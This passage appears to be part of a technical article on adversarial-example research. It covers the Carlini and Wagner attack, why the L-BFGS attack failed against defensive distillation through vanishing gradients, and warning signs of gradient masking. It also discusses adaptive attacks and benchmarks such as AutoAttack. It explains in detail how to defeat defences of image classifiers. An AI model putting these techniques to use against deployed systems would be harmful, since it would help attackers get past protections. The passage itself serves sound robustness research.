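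where the $z_i$ are the logits at $x + r$. It falls as the target catches up with the leading label and is zero from then on, so that only the distance counts once the attack has succeeded. (A further parameter, zero by default, can require the target to lead by a margin.)

The first two-pixel example shows how much this helps. At a distance $d$ towards the boundary, the loss is $1 - 5d$ until it reaches zero at $d = 0.2$. With the squared length, the attack therefore minimises

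$$d^2 + C \max(1 - 5d,\ 0)$$

For $C$ below 0.08, the solution is $d = 2.5C$, which falls short of the boundary at $d = 0.2$. For every larger $C$, the solution is exactly 0.2. With cross-entropy, only $C = 0.16$ gives the nearest image, and any larger value moves the image past the boundary. The new loss makes the result much less sensitive to the choice of constant, at least for a linear classifier.

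On a neural network, a large constant can still lead the search to a poor local minimum, because the first steps follow whatever direction lowers the loss fastest and ignore the distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with constants below 0.1 and always succeeded with constants above 1, but the larger constants gave longer perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore choose the smallest constant that works. In their tests, this came within 5% of the best constant's result 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time.

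The change of variables replaces each pixel with a function of a new variable $w_i$:

$$x_i + r_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1, and the program can use a solver that does not support bounds. However, pixels near black or white respond weakly to changes in $w_i$. A pixel with value $v$ changes at the rate $2v(1-v)$, which is 0.5 for mid-grey but only about 0.02 at $v = 0.01$. A completely black pixel would need an infinite $w_i$ and would never move, so Carlini and Wagner use a factor slightly larger than one half.

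The later attack replaced L-BFGS-B with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, gave perturbations of the same quality, but Adam found them much faster. The attack runs Adam 20 times per image for 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 in total. Most of these iterations are a precaution, since Adam came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases. The attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, but it can process hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor, which the usual L-BFGS software cannot.

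### The test of seven losses

Carlini and Wagner chose their loss by experiment. They tried seven losses with three ways of keeping pixels valid and reported the results for 1,000 MNIST attacks. The table covers two of the three ways, the change of variables and clipping the pixels to the valid range after each step. It gives the success rate and the average distortion of successful attacks, both with random target labels.

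| Loss | Change of variables | Success | Clipping after each step | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% | 4.11 | 100% |
| Gap between probabilities | 3.22 | 44% | 15.06 | 74% |
| Gap between probabilities, smoothed | 3.47 | 44% | 15.84 | 74% |
| One half minus the target's probability | 4.03 | 55% | 7.60 | 71% |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
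| Gap between logits | 3.47 | 100% | 3.41 | 100% |
| Gap between logits, smoothed | 3.53 | 100% | 3.43 | 100% |

(The formula printed for the logarithmic loss takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so it must contain a misprint.)

The gap between logits was the best of the losses that always succeeded. Carlini and Wagner's claim that cross-entropy was the worst of the seven losses is true only if failures are ignored, because three of the others failed on a quarter to more than half of the attacks. The method for keeping pixels valid made little difference with the best losses, though simple clipping did slightly better than the change of variables.

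Cross-entropy's average of 4.35 is 25% higher than the 3.47 for the gap between logits, but the real difference in length is probably about 12%, because the table probably reports squared L2 distances, although it labels them L2 distances. Its figures for the gap between logits are 1.94 for the easiest targets, 3.47 for random targets and 6.03 for the hardest. These are close to the squares of the distances in Carlini and Wagner's main results for the final attack on MNIST, which are 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60.

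### Why cross-entropy does worse

Carlini and Wagner trace the result to the constant that multiplies the loss. The search leaves the original image only if this constant is larger than the inverse of the loss's gradient there. They report that the average gradient of the cross-entropy is about $2^{-20}$ near the original image but $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, roughly 500,000 times as large. A constant large enough to start the search therefore makes the loss overwhelm the distance as soon as the image approaches the boundary, so no single value works in both places.

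The argument holds for a loss that uses the target's probability directly, but not for one that uses its logarithm. Suppose the target's probability at the original image is $p = 2^{-20}$, about one in a million. As the target's logit rises, $p$ increases at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and 0.25 at a tie between two labels. The cross-entropy $-\log p$ falls at the rate $1 - p$, which is almost 1 at the original image and 0.5 at the tie. Its gradient is therefore largest where the reported gradient is smallest. In the two-pixel example, the cross-entropy gradient falls from 3.66 at the original image to 2.5 at the boundary.

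The reported gradients look more like those of the loss "one half minus the target's probability", for which Carlini and Wagner found an average constant of about a million. The cross-entropy for a target label should not have this problem in exact arithmetic, although rounding in the softmax function can flatten it, as happened with defensive distillation. Its perturbations are probably longer because cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence in the target rises, even after the label has changed. It also pushes the image away from every other label at once, as the three-label example showed.

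### A comparison without L-BFGS

Carlini and Wagner compared cross-entropy with other losses under the same solver, but they did not try L-BFGS-B as a solver. Their main comparison also has no results for the L-BFGS attack. They used DeepFool as the best earlier L2 attack because it finds closer adversarial examples than L-BFGS. DeepFool is untargeted, so to make the comparison fair, they ran their own attack against all nine wrong labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and kept the closest result.

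| Dataset | Carlini and Wagner, easiest label | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 |

DeepFool's perturbations were 55% longer than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST and five times as long on CIFAR-10. These figures can't be combined with Moosavi-Dezfooli's to show that Carlini and Wagner's attack beats L-BFGS by even more, because the networks were different and Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool. In Moosavi-Dezfooli's test, the L-BFGS perturbations were within 4% of DeepFool's length on one CIFAR-10 network. If DeepFool's perturbations there were also about five times as long as necessary, so were those of L-BFGS. If they were close to the minimum, Carlini and Wagner's version of DeepFool may have been unusually weak. Finding out which explanation is right would require running all three attacks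 on the same network.

Carlini and Wagner's attack had an average L2 distance of 1.76 for random target labels on MNIST, the same as the distance for one of Szegedy's small networks. The match is a coincidence and does not show that the two attacks are equally good, because Carlini and Wagner attacked a different network, a convolutional one with 99.5% accuracy.

### Attacks that adjust as they go

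Most later minimum-distance attacks do not use a separate search over constants. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which Rony, Hafemann and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes a gradient step and then rescales the perturbation to the current radius. The radius shrinks when the image is adversarial and grows when it is not, so the image moves back and forth across the boundary. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) also adjusts a radius. The augmented Lagrangian attack ALMA and Primal-Dual Gradient Descent (PDGD) instead update the weight on the constraint during a single run.

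In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran the most extensive comparison of such attacks. They tested 102 implementations from public libraries and original code on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The researchers scored each attack against the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image, so an attack that matched it on every image would score 100%.

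DDN came first for L2 distance on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it scored 92.9%, level with APGD, a projected gradient attack that adapts its step size. FMN and PDGD were also in the top five, with scores above 90%. Two versions of DeepFool scored only 40.6% and 32.3%. (Rony is an author of both DDN and AttackBench, although the team has published the code.)

Carlini and Wagner's attack ranked in neither the top five nor the bottom five for L2 distance. Its usual settings need far more than the 2,000 passes allowed, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten its search, and the result is weak evidence of how it performs with unlimited time. They did not test the L-BFGS attack, which could have run at most 1,000 iterations within that limit. That is enough for six full solver runs of 150 iterations each, but a search with a fine tolerance can need 29 runs.

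The comparison also shows that an attack's score depends heavily on its implementation. The original version of APGD scored 36.2% for L2 distance on ImageNet, while another library's version scored 95.9%. One difference was that the original used cross-entropy as its loss, while the other used a ratio based on logits. In another library, APGD's score for L1 distance on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to about 26% because the default settings used five random starts instead of one and exhausted the limit. These differences are much larger than the 4% to 30% that separated DeepFool from L-BFGS in 2015, so a comparison based on one implementation of each attack can easily mislead.

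Nearly all the best attacks in AttackBench rescale the gradient so that its size does not determine the length of the step, and most reduce the step size over time. A very small gradient therefore does not stop the search, as long as its direction is still usable. L-BFGS-B instead stops when the gradient is small enough, on the assumption that it has reached a minimum.

By 2026, the leading approach was to combine attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built ensembles from a pool of recent minimum-distance attacks and divided a fixed number of passes among them. The pool contained neither L-BFGS nor Carlini and Wagner's attack. For L2 distance, the selection procedure chose ALMA, PDGD and a new minimum-distance version of APGD. It gave PDGD about half of the largest budget, which was 12,000 passes per image.

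DDN was in the pool but received no passes. The procedure favours attacks that improve on what the others have already found, so DDN had not necessarily become weak. Scionis and colleagues compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 defended networks that they had not used in the selection. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that tests one distance limit at a time. The L2 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks with 4,000 passes, whereas AutoAttack used up to 7,566 for a single limit.

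Targeting a particular label also remains useful when any wrong label would do. With the largest budget, the L2 ensemble uses 4,700 of its 12,000 passes on targeted runs, and it counts a run as successful if the image ends up with any wrong label. Both benchmarks score attacks relative to the smallest perturbation that any attack found, so an ensemble that scores 99% may still produce perturbations noticeably larger than the true minimum.

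## Defensive distillation: a defence the attack could not test

The attacks compared so far differed mostly in how small a perturbation they found, but the L-BFGS attack found none against defensive distillation, one of the most promising defences of 2015. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced this training method and reported that it cut the success rate of a different attack from about 95% to below 0.5%. Adversarial examples still existed close to the original images, but both attacks failed to find them because of the way they used the network's outputs.

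### Training on soft labels

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. A large network, the teacher, gives each training image a probability for every label, and a smaller network learns to reproduce these probabilities, called soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". Soft labels like these carry more information than the correct label alone. Defensive distillation keeps the second network the same size as the teacher because its aim is robustness, not compression.

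Both networks use a softmax function with a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. At $T = 100$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give almost equal probabilities of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. The method has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the correct labels at a high temperature $T$.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as soft labels.
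3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at $T$.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to discourage overconfident predictions. They showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. They argued that this low sensitivity would persist at temperature 1 because the weights stay the same, but said this needed further formal analysis.

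The weak point is the assumption that the logits stay fixed. Training at $T = 100$ still rewards the teacher for confident predictions, so it learns logits about 100 times as large to make up for the division by $T$, and the second network learns to copy them. When that network runs at temperature 1, its large logits are no longer divided by 100.

### What the original experiment tested

Papernot and colleagues used their own saliency-map attack instead of the L-BFGS attack. It changes a few pixels by a large amount. At each step, it uses the derivatives of the network's outputs to find the pixels that would most raise the output for the target label relative to the other labels, and sets them to a fixed extreme value. It can change at most 112 values, which on MNIST is 14.3% of the image.

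They attacked 100 images from each dataset, trying all nine wrong labels for each image. The table gives the share of the 900 attempts on each dataset that succeeded.

| Distillation temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation had little effect on accuracy. At $T = 20$, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

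Papernot and colleagues also estimated robustness by the average share of pixels that the attack had to change. On MNIST this rose from 1.55% to about 14%, which they presented as a large gain. But the attack stops trying at almost exactly 14%, so the figure probably reflects failed attempts more than the distance to any adversarial example.

Another of their measurements was a clue to the real cause. At $T = 100$, the average size of the gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with eight for the ordinary network. They took this as a sign that the network had become smoother. But their software used 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about $10^{-38}$ and cannot represent anything much smaller than $10^{-45}$.

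They acknowledged that L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method or a genetic algorithm might still defeat the defence, but thought it would probably help against these too. Papernot and McDaniel later reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

### Why L-BFGS stops where it starts

Carlini and Wagner trained their own distilled network at $T = 100$ and measured the sum of the absolute values of its logits, which averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. A small calculation shows how logits this large affect the softmax function. The logits in the second pair of rows are 100 times those in the first pair.

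| | First label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Logits after distillation | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Probability | Almost 1 | $4 \times 10^{-44}$ | $1 \times 10^{-87}$ |

Suppose the third label is the target. Its probability $p$ changes with its own logit at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.08 for the ordinary network. After distillation, $p$ is too small for a 32-bit number, so both it and this rate round to zero. The program then computes no change in the target's probability, whichever way it adjusts the image.

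The L-BFGS attack starts from the original image, where the gradient of the squared length is also zero. The total gradient is therefore zero, which meets the solver's stopping condition, so the solver returns the image unchanged. Searching for a different constant $C$ cannot help, because multiplying a zero gradient by a larger $C$ still gives zero.

None of this moves the boundary between labels. In the first two-pixel example, multiplying the score by 100 lowers the target's probability at the original image from 0.27 to about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. But the score is still zero along the same line, so the nearest target image is still $(0.52, 0.46)$, at a distance of 0.2.

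Carlini and Wagner attribute the attack's failure to gradients too small for 32-bit arithmetic. That explanation is correct for the target's probability, $p$, but incomplete for its cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, whose gradient does not vanish in exact arithmetic even when $p$ is tiny. The computed gradient fails when a program calculates $p$ first and then takes its logarithm, because the chain rule then multiplies $1/p$ by $p(1-p)$. Once $p$ has rounded to zero, the first factor is infinite and the second is zero, so the product is undefined. Many programs avoid taking the logarithm of zero by adding a tiny constant to $p$, which makes the product zero.

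A program can avoid this by computing the loss directly from the logits, as $\log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_l$, where $l$ is the target label. PyTorch's standard cross-entropy function does this. In the example, the loss is 200, and it falls by 1 for each unit increase in the target's logit. So even Szegedy's original loss should give L-BFGS a usable gradient on a distilled network if it is computed from the logits.

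### Two repairs

Carlini and Wagner describe two ways to repair the attack. One replaces cross-entropy with their own loss, which compares the logits directly, without using softmax. They report that L-BFGS no longer fails with this loss. The other divides the logits by $T$ before applying softmax, which turns 200, 100 and 0 back into 2, 1 and 0. The label cannot change because the logits stay in the same order.

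Both repairs keep the solver and the penalty form, so the problem was in the loss and how the program evaluated it. But Carlini and Wagner do not report a success rate or an average distortion for the repaired L-BFGS attack. Their evidence about the distilled network's robustness comes from other attacks.

The saliency-map attack had a similar fault. It originally used derivatives of the logits, but against distilled networks Papernot and colleagues used derivatives of the softmax probabilities, as they told Carlini and Wagner, and these vanish too. The logit version fails for another reason. It gives every label equal weight, which causes worse mistakes when the logits are larger. For example, it will reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises the least likely label's logit by 15, even when that label has no chance of being predicted.

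A month before their main paper, Carlini and Wagner repaired the saliency-map attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) by dividing the logits by $T$ and slightly changing how the attack ranked pixels. Against a distilled network on MNIST, the repaired attack reached the target label for 96.4% of images and changed an average of 36 pixels. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on only 86% of images and changed an average of 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner caution that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned their modifications to the attack for distilled networks.

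Dividing the logits by $T$ does not make the fast gradient sign method work again, and Carlini and Wagner say they do not know why.

### The distance to the nearest examples found

Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded on every image they tried, with all three distance measures. The table compares the average L2 distances for their ordinary and distilled networks.

| Target label | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
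|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

They conclude that distillation "added almost no value", which is somewhat harsh. The distances rose by 12% to 25% on MNIST, about as much as with Gu and Rigazio's contractive network, and roughly doubled on CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 perturbations started out tiny, and even the distilled network's average of 0.60 for random targets is an RMS change of only 2.8 grey levels. Part of the increase may also be because the attack works slightly less well on distilled networks.

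Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the average distance to the adversarial examples. Over the same range, the success rate of the saliency-map attack dropped sharply, as it had for Papernot's team. So raising the temperature made that attack fail more often without moving the adversarial examples any further away.

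Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and required the target's logit to exceed all others by a margin $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 20$, nearly all the examples transferred between two ordinary networks trained on different halves of MNIST. Nearly all also transferred to a distilled network once $\kappa$ reached 40. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), two of the defence's inventors acknowledged that attackers could evade it, partly through transfer, and proposed a modified version.

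### When a failed attack is evidence

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack can find adversarial examples when they exist. Researchers can test this by removing the limit on the perturbation. An attacker who may change an image completely can always turn it into a picture of something else, so an attack that still fails must be broken.

The L-BFGS attack has this check built in because it sets no limit on distance. If any valid image gets the target label, a perfect search would find one. So when the attack returns nothing, the search has failed, and the result is not evidence of robustness. The saliency-map attack's failures were harder to interpret because it stopped after 112 changes.

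Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, made the unlimited attack one of five warning signs of gradient masking, in which a defence leaves an attack without useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. The signs are:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
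- An attack with no distance limit does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger distance limit does not increase the success rate.

Defensive distillation showed at least the second sign, since adversarial examples from an ordinary network fooled it when direct attacks with the usual losses did not. A defence can still mask gradients without showing any of the five signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that add random noise to the network.

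Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference in 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. If a defence contained a step with no usable derivative, the attack ran that step normally on the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If a defence was randomised, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws.

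One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, like the level on a thermometer. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone, in the form developed by Mądry's group, kept 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The inventors had trained the network against a weak attack, and it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

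### Adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues concluded that every proposed defence needs testing with an adaptive attack, one that an attacker designs after seeing the complete defence. Gu and Rigazio's attack on their combined autoencoder and classifier was an early example. An attacker could have adapted to defensive distillation just by dividing the logits by $T$.

Researchers took up this advice quickly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still defeated, at least in part, all thirteen recent defences they studied, although nearly all the inventors had run adaptive attacks. One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

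Tramèr and colleagues' attacks needed no new techniques and were usually simpler than those the defences' inventors had used. Much of the work was in choosing the loss. In several of the original tests, the loss matched the attack's goal so poorly that even a perfect solver could have minimised it without producing an adversarial example. This is a deeper fault than the one in distillation, where the loss was suitable but its computed gradient was zero. Against several defences that detect adversarial examples, Tramèr and colleagues created inputs whose internal representations resembled another image's, as Sabour's team had done with L-BFGS-B.

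No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated. Testing a defence this way therefore takes a lot of work, and the defence's reported accuracy depends partly on the skill and patience of whoever attacked it.

### The case for fixed attacks

A fixed attack avoids both problems. Testing every network with the same program and settings makes it easier to attribute differences in the results to the networks, and it lets anyone repeat the test. The L-BFGS attack was never fully fixed in this way because its implementations differed so much.

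Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack for this purpose in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks that have no settings to tune, and a network counts as correct on an image only if all four fail. It takes about as much computation as the average evaluation it was meant to improve. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that AutoAttack, although fixed, lowered the measured accuracy of all but one of more than 50 defended models, often by more than ten percentage points.

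Two of the four attacks also guard against the failure that stopped L-BFGS. Square Attack uses random search and needs no gradients. Another attack uses the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which divides the gap between the correct label's logit and the largest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the first label is correct, the ratio is $1/2$ for the logits 2, 1 and 0, and also $1/2$ for 200, 100 and 0, so multiplying the logits by 100 does not change this loss.

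*RobustBench* (2020) made AutoAttack the basis of a public leaderboard. The leaderboard had more than 120 defended models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and *VanillaBench* (2026) called it the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. For each model, it gives the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest known accuracy under any attack. This is a sensible compromise because a fixed attack makes models comparable, and an adaptive attack can still correct the result.

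The standard has limits, though. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), leaderboards of this kind exclude defences that are hard to test, such as those with random or non-differentiable parts. Attacks also need checking, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that a flawed attack can invalidate any robustness claim that depends on it.

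### Recent cases

The numerical failure behind defensive distillation still occurs, even without a deliberate defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes attacks on networks that read marks on ballot papers. Some of these networks were so confident that they gave one label a probability of exactly 1, and their gradients came out as zero. The cause was again limited numerical precision, and a modified version of the DLR loss overcame it. (The standard version needs at least three labels, and these networks had two.)

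Researchers now often design experiments to distinguish masking from real robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and reconstruct an image to remove a perturbation. One, called Hyperprior, resisted attacks that computed gradients through the whole defence but failed against black-box attacks and attacks with approximate gradients. This pattern is typical of masking. Against another defence, the attack with true gradients was the strongest or close to it, so masking probably explains little of that defence's robustness. At the largest distance limit, however, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better, which suggests some masking remained.

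Even established methods need such checks. *Auto-ART* cites evidence that TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. Adversarial training in general has withstood adaptive attacks, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), but it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs and does not protect against kinds of attack it was not trained on.

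The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that defences for language models are even harder to evaluate, because it is less clear what counts as a successful attack or a small change to the input. Adaptive attacks on these models also take so much computation that independent researchers may rarely repeat the kind of testing that exposed the weakness of defensive distillation.
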